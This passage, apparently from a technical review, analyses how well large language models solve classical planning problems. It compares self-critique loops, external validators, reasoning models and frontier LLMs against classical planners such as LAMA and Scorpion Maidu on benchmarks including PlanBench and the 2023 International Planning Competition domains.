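Rejecting valid plans is also harmful. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. It solved 4 of 100 problems without self-critique and none with it, because the loop discarded correct plans and continued.

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results from self-critique by telling the model how to check a plan. Their prompt defines each action and instructs the model to go through the plan in order, check each action's preconditions and write out the next state. Given these results, Kambhampati and colleagues' conclusion in their 2024 position paper that LLMs "cannot verify plans and thus cannot improve by self-critiquing" was too strong.

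Self-critique improved the scores of models from 2024 on the 600 PlanBench problems. The planning prompt included 16 solved examples, and the models had up to ten rounds of revision. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the critic voted five times on each plan. That was 2.2 points below the 91.5% it reached with VAL, an external plan validator, as the critic. With self-critique, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

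The step-by-step check was essential. On a set of 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique without solved examples for the critic raised Gemini's score from about 56% to 80%. When the critic prompt lacked the instruction to verify each action, the score rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. GPT-4's weak self-critique in 2023 may therefore have been partly due to its prompt, though the models differ. Writing out states helps more with checking than with planning, probably because a critic only has to apply the transition function to actions it is given, while a planner also has to choose them.

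When Gemini critiqued its own plans, its most common error as a critic was still approving wrong ones, so its approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct. In Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised its score from 22% to 38%. Using VAL as the critic did no better, which means the remaining failures came from writing plans, not judging them. On a harder set of Logistics problems, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 19% to 33%, compared with 39% when VAL was the critic.

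More recent models do some of this checking without a separate critic. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of Gemini's reasoning on a Blocksworld problem, in which the model compares its plan and the block names with the initial state before answering. The summary leaves out most of the reasoning, so it's hard to tell how thorough the check was.

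### What a validator adds

Kambhampati's group concluded from its experiments that the LLM should propose plans and another program should evaluate them. In this arrangement, which the group calls LLM-Modulo, the LLM writes a candidate plan, one or more critics check it, and the problems they find go into the next prompt. For classical planning problems the critic can be VAL, which guarantees that the loop is sound but not that it is complete. The loop requires a correct formal model of the domain, which the group suggests LLMs could help draft as long as people check it.

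The loop gives the LLM both information about its mistakes and more attempts. The 2024 follow-up separated the two by having GPT-4 answer the same prompt repeatedly until VAL accepted a plan. The table lists the number of problems solved out of 100, with up to 15 rounds unless otherwise noted.

| What the LLM receives after a failed plan | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 40 | 4 |
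| The original prompt again | 68 | 9 |
| The original prompt again, up to 25 attempts | 72 | 14 |
| Its failed plans and a message that they are wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Its failed plans and the first error in each | 87 | 8 |
| Its failed plans and every error in each | 83 | 6 |

In Blocksworld, 47 more problems were solved with the full loop, and resampling alone accounts for 28 of them. Even that gain depends on the validator, VAL, to pick out a valid plan. GPT-4 solved only 42 problems when the most common of its 15 plans was chosen without VAL, because the valid plans it wrote often didn't recur enough to be the most common.

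The group concluded that the content of the criticism matters little and that most of the benefit comes from "having enough guesses and a sound verifier". This fits Mystery Blocksworld, where every method did badly, but I don't think it fits ordinary Blocksworld, where feedback naming the first error solved 87 of 100 problems and resampling solved 68. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The useful part seems to be the explanation of what went wrong, since only telling the model that its plan was wrong did no better than resampling. However, resampling uses far fewer tokens because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

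These results also cast doubt on part of the comparison in Sel and colleagues' paper. A sound validator accepts every valid plan, so adding one can't lower a model's score if the prompt stays the same. Yet Sel and colleagues report that Claude scored 19% in Blocksworld with LLM-Modulo and 43% with a chain-of-thought prompt alone. Probably either the LLM-Modulo prompt suited Claude badly or the program failed to read Claude's plans. The comparison is fairer for GPT-4, which scored 82% in Blocksworld with either method. A user could also combine the two methods.

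### Leaving the search to a planner

An LLM can also help without writing the plan. In LLM+P, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a person supplies the PDDL domain file and the LLM translates an English description of the problem into a PDDL problem file. A classical planner then finds the plan, and the LLM translates it into English. This leaves the search to a program that is good at it, though Kambhampati and colleagues complain that it reduces LLMs to "glorified translators".

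The translation is the weak point. Take the three-block problem from the first section, in which C is on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose the LLM correctly records that C is on A but also lists A as clear. The planner can then put B on C and pick up A from underneath both. VAL will accept this plan because it checks it against the same faulty file. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain and help write problem files from English.

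The LLM can instead write the heuristic that guides a planner's search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp did this in another 2025 paper, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. For each domain, they asked an LLM for several heuristics in Python, tested them on training problems and kept the best one. A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make the plan invalid, because the search is still sound. With the chosen heuristics, the planner solved more new problems than with the standard general-purpose ones. It also needs the LLM only once per domain, whereas LLM+P needs it for every problem.

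### Critique-centred refinement

A newer version of the critique loop trains the LLM for its part. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, to write plans and another to repair them. The critic is a conventional program. It runs VAL and then works out why a required fact is missing, sorting the errors into three kinds. In the three-block problem, they would look like this:

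- Missing support: the plan picks up A, but no action ever makes A clear.
- Incorrect ordering: the plan does unstack C from A, but only after trying to pick up A.
- Threatened support: B is clear at the start, but the plan stacks A on it before trying to pick it up.

The repair model then inserts, deletes, replaces or reorders actions and leaves the rest of the plan alone.

The test set had 480 problems from eight domains, and a third of them had reference plans of more than 80 actions. The first plans were valid for 81.7% of the problems. Repair raised this to 85.2% after one round, 88.3% after two and 90.8% after three, with the largest gains on the hard problems. Three rounds of targeted repair fixed 44 plans, only about ten more than rewriting the whole plan (32) or rewriting both the reasoning and the plan (35). Liu and colleagues did not compare these strategies with plain resampling,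 so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the critic's explanations.

The system learned from 24,000 training examples in the same eight domains, so this is not a result about prompting. But the paper also tested prompts on the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 1 of the 480 problems when it answered directly and 158 with a chain-of-thought prompt. Self-critique raised this only to 167, while a vote among three chain-of-thought answers raised it to 220. Larger general-purpose models did far better without any training on these domains. Kimi-K2.5 solved 89.4% of the problems, almost as many as the trained system with its critic.

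## Reasoning models: o1 on PlanBench and the failures that remained

Chain-of-thought prompts and critique loops make a general-purpose LLM work through a problem before it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to do this without special prompting. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on the 600 PlanBench Blocksworld problems. It solved 587 of them (97.8%), while the best earlier model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 376 (62.6%).

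### How a reasoning model differs

GPT-4 and its contemporaries learned mostly by predicting the next piece of text, and then from people's ratings of their answers. A reasoning model goes through a further stage of reinforcement learning. In outline, the model writes many attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning. A scoring procedure marks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. The model can pick up habits such as trying a move and going back when it fails, without people having to write out the reasoning for it.

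OpenAI did not publish o1's design, and it hid the model's reasoning from users. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with the extra training stage, perhaps combined with a procedure that compares several lines of reasoning before choosing one.

The amount of reasoning o1-preview does varies with the problem. It took an average of 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 seconds for one with deceptive names and 111 seconds for one with random strings as names.

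### The scores on PlanBench

These are the numbers of valid plans out of 600, with no solved example in the prompt:

| System | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not tested |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The bigger improvement was on Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version. With plain prompts, every earlier model had solved less than 5% of the problems with deceptive names, while o1-preview solved 52.8%. It also solved 37.3% of the problems with random names, given only a formal PDDL description. Kambhampati's group accepted that pattern matching on familiar words can't explain this result, and began to call o1 an "approximate reasoner", having called earlier LLMs approximate retrievers.

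o1-preview still lost nearly half its score when only the vocabulary changed. The further drop from 317 to 224 is harder to interpret because the prompt format changed along with the names. Adding a solved example lowered o1-preview's score with deceptive names from 317 to 247, as it had lowered many older models' scores on ordinary Blocksworld.

Later reasoning models did not all inherit this ability. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several models on 300 Blocksworld problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek R1's written working solved 81% with ordinary names but only 8% with disguised ones. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, went from 92% to 18% with a chain-of-thought prompt. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model about as large as the first, did well on both versions, but its successful answers to the disguised problems typically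 needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of working. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

### Impossible goals and the cost of o1

A planner should also recognize when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the Blocksworld problems impossible by adding one fact to each goal. In the three-block problem from the first section, where the goal is A on B and B on C, adding "C on A" would make the goal impossible because the blocks would have to rest on one another in a circle.

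o1-preview recognised 27 of the 100 as impossible. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19 and a full, necessarily invalid plan for the other 54. With random names it recognised only 16%, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

The four ordinary LLMs that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. They also rarely recognised an impossible task, and at least 13 of the 32 times they did were on a single task, in which a robot has no gripper that can pick anything up. o1-preview was more likely to call a problem unsolvable, but when the problem used unfamiliar vocabulary, that answer was weak evidence that no solution existed.

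o1-preview was also expensive. At September 2024 prices, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, $3.69 with o1-mini, $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.65 with GPT-4o. OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning as output, and users could not control its length. Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, but this comparison assumes someone has already written the problem in PDDL, as the researchers had here.

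### Longer plans and compounding errors

The original PlanBench problems have at most five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions. It solved 23.6% of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions.

As with the tall towers in the previous section, small errors may have compounded. With accuracy p per action and independent errors, a plan of n actions is fully correct with probability pⁿ:

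| Accuracy per action | 10 actions | 25 actions | 50 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A model that is right 99% of the time looks reliable on short plans and fails on most plans of 100 actions.

But this does not account for o1-preview's results. If the plans behind its 97.8% had six actions on average, its accuracy per action would be about 99.6%, and at that rate it should have solved 86% of problems with 40-action plans. It solved 24% of problems with plans of 40 actions or fewer, so its accuracy per action must have fallen as the problems grew. With twenty blocks, the model has more to keep track of and more moves to choose from at every step. The preview version may also have reached a limit on its hidden reasoning, which stopped getting longer on the harder problems. Valmeekam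 and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had imposed such a limit.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful for a model that can revise its plan. If the model checks its work and corrects nine out of ten wrong actions, an error rate of 1% becomes 0.1%, and the chance of a correct 100-action plan rises from 37% to 90%. Errors can also share a cause. A model that misreads the initial state may get many actions wrong in that problem and none in the next. In the extreme case, if all the wrong actions fall in 1% of the problems, the other 99% of plans are correct however long they are. But a shared cause makes checking less useful, because a model that misread a rule while planning may well misread it again while checking.

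### SokoBench: one box in a corridor

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of plan length using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Ordinary Sokoban is hard because a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. Monti and colleagues removed that difficulty by using a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player just moves toward the goal until the box reaches it, so the number of moves grows with the length of the corridor.

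The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares, in steps of 5, and each appeared in four orientations. The models were DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B (both August 2025). Each model had eight attempts at every map, with one solved example in the prompt and a limit of 32,768 tokens. All three did fairly well on short corridors, declined beyond about 25 to 30 moves and failed almost completely on the longest ones.

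A corridor requires almost no planning, although Monti and colleagues describe the result as a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". Once the model knows the direction, it only has to write the right number of identical moves, and the test marks an answer wrong if it is off by one. The maps were plain text with spaces for empty squares, so the model had to count a long run of identical characters. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscounting. They model success as (1 − p)^ℓ, where p is the chance of miscounting at each square and ℓ is the length of the corridor. The formula reproduces the general decline but not GPT-5-mini's peak at a length of 50, which they attribute to memorisation.

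On long corridors, the models also often repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they reached the token limit, so it is unclear whether a higher limit would have helped.

In a second experiment, Monti and colleagues supplied a correct PDDL domain file, GPT-5-mini wrote only the problem file, and a classical planner found the plan. This setup improved results only modestly. There were only seven syntax errors across 320 runs, but the problem file often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved a different problem from the one intended. The model would not have had to count squares if it had been given a PDDL file that listed each one by name, so SokoBench provides little evidence about how a model handles long plans when it receives the problem in that form.

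### ACPBench Hard: the parts of planning

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested the separate skills that a search program uses. It has 1,040 questions, ten for each of eight skills in each of 13 domains, and symbolic programs check the answers. The 2026 version added OpenAI's open GPT-oss models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer open models on the questions, including Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning mode on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

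| Skill | GPT-4o | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-oss 120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State what an action changes | 78 | 89 | 77 | 79 | 76 |
| Choose an action on a shortest path to the goal | 55 | 80 | 36 | 78 | – |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 24 | 68 | 57 |
| Name a fact that every plan must pass through | 29 | 56 | 20 | 49 | 54 |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 54 | 46 | 52 | 5 | – |
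| List every permitted action | 25 | 44 | 5 | 0 | 39 |
| Find the first illegal action in a plan | 62 | 26 | 53 | 70 | 93 |
| Name an action that can never become permitted | 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Kokel and colleagues report scores that are mostly below 65% and conclude that the models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying permitted actions. This conclusion is too strong, because a list counts as correct only if it contains every permitted action and no others. With partial credit for overlapping lists, o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57%. A model can also plan well without this skill, because writing a plan directly requires only one good action at each step. The skill matters more for a search program, which may miss the only solution if it never considers some permitted actions.

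Other scores reflect the test more than planning ability. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT-oss models. The R1-trained Qwen model in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* used about 2,400 tokens on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, so DeepSeek R1 may often have run out of space. That would explain why it did worse than GPT-4o on seven of the eight skills. When asked to find the first illegal action, o1-preview was exactly right only 26% of the time, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position, so about 90% of its answers were within one position.

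Qwen3.5-27B shows the clearest improvement, scoring 93% on the same skill. This matters for planning because a model that can find an illegal action can repair its own plan. Models have hardly improved at naming an action that can never become permitted. In Blocksworld, stacking a block on itself is one such action, but in most domains the model has to consider every reachable state to find one. Huang and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning improved the skills that concern a single action or state, but made little difference to those that require considering all reachable states.

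Qwen3.5-27B was also tested to find where the difficulty lies. With a complete list of the reachable facts, its score for naming a fact that can never become true rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program encoded the problem incorrectly. These results cover open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they do not show that the largest models have the same weakness.

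### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fast Downward

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested full plans on much larger problems in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025, on 102 Blocksworld problems from the International Planning Competition. Haiku can answer with or without extended reasoning, and they do not report which setting they used. They chose Haiku to control costs, and it does not represent frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rival the best planners on competition problems.

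In the direct setup, Haiku received the PDDL files and wrote a whole plan. If the plan was invalid, Haiku started again from the original prompt, without feedback on the error. In the agent setup, Haiku chose one action at a time, and a simulator applied each one and reported the new state. The agent could also ask for a list of permitted actions or return to the initial state. Every system had 180 seconds per problem.

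| System | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku 4.5, direct | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 28,488 |
| Haiku 4.5, agent | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 169,864 |

The direct score includes retries, with a median of two attempts on the problems Haiku solved and 15 on those it failed. Retrying with a validator can make up for much of the compounding error. At 99% accuracy per action, one attempt at a 100-action plan succeeds 37% of the time, but at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. Occasional slips therefore probably don't explain Haiku's failures.

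The agent solved three more problems but used six times as many tokens, and with one run per problem the difference could easily be chance. Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback, which confirms that an action was permitted but not that it brought the goal closer. Haiku judged its progress poorly, and in the direct setup it solved four of the six problems that it had abandoned as unsolvable when acting as an agent. The time limit may also have hurt the agent, which had to call the simulator for every action.

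A model can solve fewer tasks by acting step by step than by writing a complete plan. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks with its best prompt for complete plans, but at most 40% when it acted through tools. In the tool-based tests, one illegal action ended the attempt, and the agents looked at the current state before only 7% of their actions.

On the 49 problems that every system solved, Haiku's plans were usually shorter than Fast Downward's, even when Fast Downward used its remaining time to shorten them. Göbel and colleagues suggest that Haiku was recalling solutions from its training data. It could also have been using a general method, putting the blocks on the table and then rebuilding, which moves no block more than twice. Its training text would have included this method, which gives fairly short plans for new problems too. Fast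 Downward has no such knowledge of Blocksworld and has to search.

Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems, and Haiku solved five of those in at least one of its two setups. One of the agent's solutions had 186 actions. At 99% accuracy per action, a plan of that length would be fully correct only 15% of the time, but the agent received the true state after every action, so it didn't have to keep track of it alone.

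## Frontier models against competition-winning planners

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Göbel and colleagues tested it in only one domain. Corrêa and colleagues tested the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in eight domains. Their other 2025 paper, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, opens by stating that LLMs "fail to plan reliably", but in November 2025 they reported that GPT-5 solved about as many competition problems as LAMA, a widely used planner. A 2026 revision added newer models. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of 360 problems, 11 more than the best planner.

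### The competition problems

The eight domains come from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which entrants study training problems from each domain before the test. According to *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), this is the most recent track built to challenge general-purpose solvers. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems per domain, in the same size range as the competition's test set. The models can't have memorised solutions to these new problems, although their training data probably included descriptions of the domains and how to solve them.

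PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, whereas the problems here have up to 477, and LAMA's longest plan for one of them has 1,194 actions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* wrongly cites both numbers as LLM achievements.

Each model had one attempt per problem, and VAL checked the plan. The models had no tools, so they could not write and run a search program.

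The planners had one processor core, 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LLM studies usually compare against LAMA, a planner from 2010. It guides its search partly by landmarks, facts that every plan must make true at some point. DecStar splits a problem into loosely connected parts and searches each partly on its own. It won the competition's Agile track, which rewards speed. Scorpion Maidu, whose search favours states that contain something new, won the Satisficing track, which rewards short plans. Neither winner had won the Learning Track, and neither is trained on a domain in advance.

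The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | Largest problem | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 284 children | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | 470 passengers | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
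| Rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | 474 spanners | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total (of 360) | | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 problems, GPT-5 solved 205, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and DeepSeek R1 solved 157. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's higher score to its training for reasoning, which GPT-4.1 lacked.

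### Where the models lead and where they trail

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 of 90 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156.

In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, where there are loose nuts to tighten. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The worker only has to pick up enough of them on the way. LAMA often fails to plan for this because one of its heuristics ignores delete lists, as did the lenient test that Valmeekam and colleagues applied to GPT-4's plans. If nothing is deleted, a used spanner stays usable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. The heuristic therefore doesn't favor collecting the others, and the worker can't go back for them. LAMA solved only 15 problems, and its longest plan had 21 actions.

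Childsnack is about making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom have allergies. It also has a simple solution, which is to keep the safe ingredients for the children with allergies. Corrêa and colleagues observe that LLMs do especially well in domains like these, where the actions follow repetitive patterns.

But repetition doesn't explain everything. In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and it can fetch them one at a time without looking ahead. All three planners solved every problem, while the best LLM solved 36. The hard part for an LLM is probably writing a very long plan without a mistake. GPT-5 did write a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 actions, the longest from any of the models. LAMA's Miconic plans had at most 1,438 actions, so GPT-5's was at least 291 actions longer than LAMA's for the same problem.

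The planners' largest lead is in Rovers, where vehicles on another planet collect samples, take pictures and send back data. LAMA solved 34 of these problems and no LLM solved more than 16. Each rover has its own equipment and permitted routes, so a model has far more to look up at each step than in Spanner. This may explain the gap, though Corrêa and colleagues don't analyse the failures. Both LLMs and planners struggled with Sokoban, where even Scorpion Maidu solved fewer than half of the problems.

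### How much a lead of 11 problems means

Treat each system's 360 results as independent samples, with coverages p₁ and p₂ and n = 360. The standard error of the difference is then

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.681 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and p₂ = 0.650 for Scorpion Maidu, the standard error of the difference is 0.035, or about 12.7 problems. Gemini's lead of 11 problems is smaller than one standard error.

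Both systems attempted the same problems, though, so a better test uses only the problems that one of them solved and the other didn't. The domain totals imply at least 79 of these, because Gemini led by 45 problems across four domains and Scorpion Maidu by 34 across the other four. If each system were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 79 problems, one of them would lead by 11 or more about a quarter of the time. If they differed on more problems, such a lead would be even more likely by chance.

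The comparison depends more on the choice of domains than either calculation shows. Each system won four of the eight domains, and one more like Rovers would have put Scorpion Maidu ahead. Giving each model a single attempt also adds noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner problems with ordinary names and 41 with disguised names, although disguising the names should only have made the problems harder.

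Gemini's lead of 41 problems over LAMA is about three standard errors, and GPT-5 and LAMA are practically tied. No LLM from before 2025 came close to these scores. The word "rival" in the paper's title is well supported, but the abstract's statement that Gemini "outperforms the strongest planner baseline" is true only of this set of problems.

Someone with a planning problem could also run all three planners side by side. Counting only the best planner's results in each domain, the three solved 253 problems, more than Gemini, and their combined total may be higher. Gemini and Scorpion Maidu together solved at least 279, because they do well in different domains.

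### Recognising a disguised domain

Corrêa and colleagues also tested the models on a version of every problem in which random strings replaced the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek R1's from 157 to 93.

Gemini sometimes recognised a domain even though every name was a random string. Its reasoning identified a grid with things to push around as Sokoban, for example. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It could use whatever it had learned in training about the four it recognised, so the table separates their results from those of the other four. The first score in each pair is for ordinary names.

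| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven problems in the domains it recognised and seven in those it did not. If its success had depended on recognising the domain, it should have lost many more in the unrecognised domains. It still solved 134 problems there, 95% of its earlier score, which is good evidence that it can work from the stated rules.

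Recognition may still have protected Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first four domains, despite the equal losses, because the disguise seems to do more damage there. GPT-5 lost 41% of its score in those domains and 17% in the others, while DeepSeek R1 lost 76% and 24%. This explanation is a guess, because the paper describes recognition only for Gemini.

It's also hard to be sure that Gemini never recognised the other four domains. Google's public interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, and a summary can leave out a domain's name.

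Recovering the names can help. In one experiment from *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini translated a disguised domain back into meaningful names, and its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. Unlike memorising a solution, this isn't cheating, because the model has to identify the domain from its rules and then still solve a new problem.

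*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, citing the drops under obfuscation as confirmation that recent progress "rests on world-knowledge exploitation rather than symbolic search". This fits GPT-4.1, which solved none of the obfuscated problems, and partly fits DeepSeek R1, but it is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 94% of its score without any meaningful names. The sceptics may still be right that Gemini isn't searching the way a planner does. Its reasoning includes both general problem-solving techniques and methods for particular domains, and a method that works for every problem in a domain makes most of the search unnecessary.

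### When the model fails

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, almost a third. The comparison counts both an LLM's invalid plan and a planner's timeout as unsolved. But a planner that times out returns no plan, while an invalid plan can look just like a valid one, perhaps with a single illegal action hundreds of steps in.

A user who has a formal model of the domain can catch such plans with VAL and retry. Corrêa and colleagues allowed no retries. Haiku's successes in the previous section took a median of two attempts, so Gemini would probably have solved more than 245 problems if it had been allowed to retry after each invalid plan. Without a formal model, the user has to trust the plan or check it by hand.

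The study also doesn't test whether frontier models can tell that a problem has no solution. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a different kind of task, in which models planned the use of software tools and some of the requests were impossible. When a request contained contradictory requirements, GPT-5 refused 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 65%. When necessary information was missing, they refused only 40% and 43% of the time.

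These rates are much better than the results on formal planning problems, probably because it is easier to see that these tasks are impossible. GPT-4o refused 78% of the contradictory requests, almost as many as GPT-5, but it was one of the four models that rarely recognised an unsolvable task in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. A contradiction is often visible in the request itself, whereas showing that a planning problem is unsolvable can require ruling out every reachable state. The tool tests also used another LLM to judge the answers, while the planning tests used a formal model.

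### What the plans cost

The planners typically took seconds on the problems they solved. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, at least 125 times the planners' limit. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that LLMs use "orders of magnitude" more energy and time than the planners, but they report no measurements of either. The memory figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because one copy of the model can serve many users. Even so, the LLM almost certainly uses more computing resources on a problem that Scorpion Maidu solves in seconds.

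Long plans take the most reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan on a set of large Blocksworld problems. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at the same rate, its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens would be enough for about 1,400 actions. It used far more reasoning on disguised problems than on ordinary ones and sometimes reached the limit, so some of its failures may be due to the limit rather than a wrong approach to the problem.

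The expense of planning with an LLM is easiest to justify where planners fail, as they often do in Childsnack. Even there, it would probably be cheaper to have an LLM write one heuristic for the whole domain. Corrêa and colleagues also mention that LLMs can handle ordinary language and incomplete descriptions. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the models received the same complete PDDL files as the planners.

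### Plans of any length

Any valid plan counted as a success, regardless of its length. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, even when part of a tower was already right. If 99 blocks of a 100-block tower are in place and the last one is on the table, the shortest plan has two actions, but this method needs almost 400.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, which comes from Google DeepMind, examined how close Gemini 3 Pro gets to the shortest plan. In most of its Blocksworld problems, the blocks that belong in the goal tower start in separate towers, underneath other blocks. The planner has to dig each one out, at two actions for every block on top of it, and then stack them, at two actions for each except the lowest. With m goal blocks, and d(b) blocks on top of goal block b, the shortest plan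 therefore has

Σ 2d(b) + 2(m − 1)

actions. In one of the problems, two blocks have to be stacked, with seven blocks on top of one and three on top of the other. The shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

In a series of problems with increasing numbers of goal blocks, LAMA failed or produced increasingly long plans beyond about 25 blocks. Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. An optimal planner solved none of the problems within 60 seconds.

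The paper's results fall well short of its abstract's claim that LLMs track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series but found a shortest plan for only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower contained two goal blocks, it still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%.

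The DeepMind researchers also rewrote the problems as puzzles about the nodes and edges of a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini began to fail at a smaller size, around 90 goal blocks, but still solved many of the problems. This agrees with its results on the disguised competition problems.

Most of these problems are unusually easy to solve optimally, because digging out one goal block doesn't interfere with digging out another. Optimal planning is harder when the parts of a goal interact, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep "a decisive advantage" on such problems. An optimal planner also guarantees that no shorter plan exists. An LLM may write a shortest plan, but VAL can confirm only that the plan is valid.

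### Models released since

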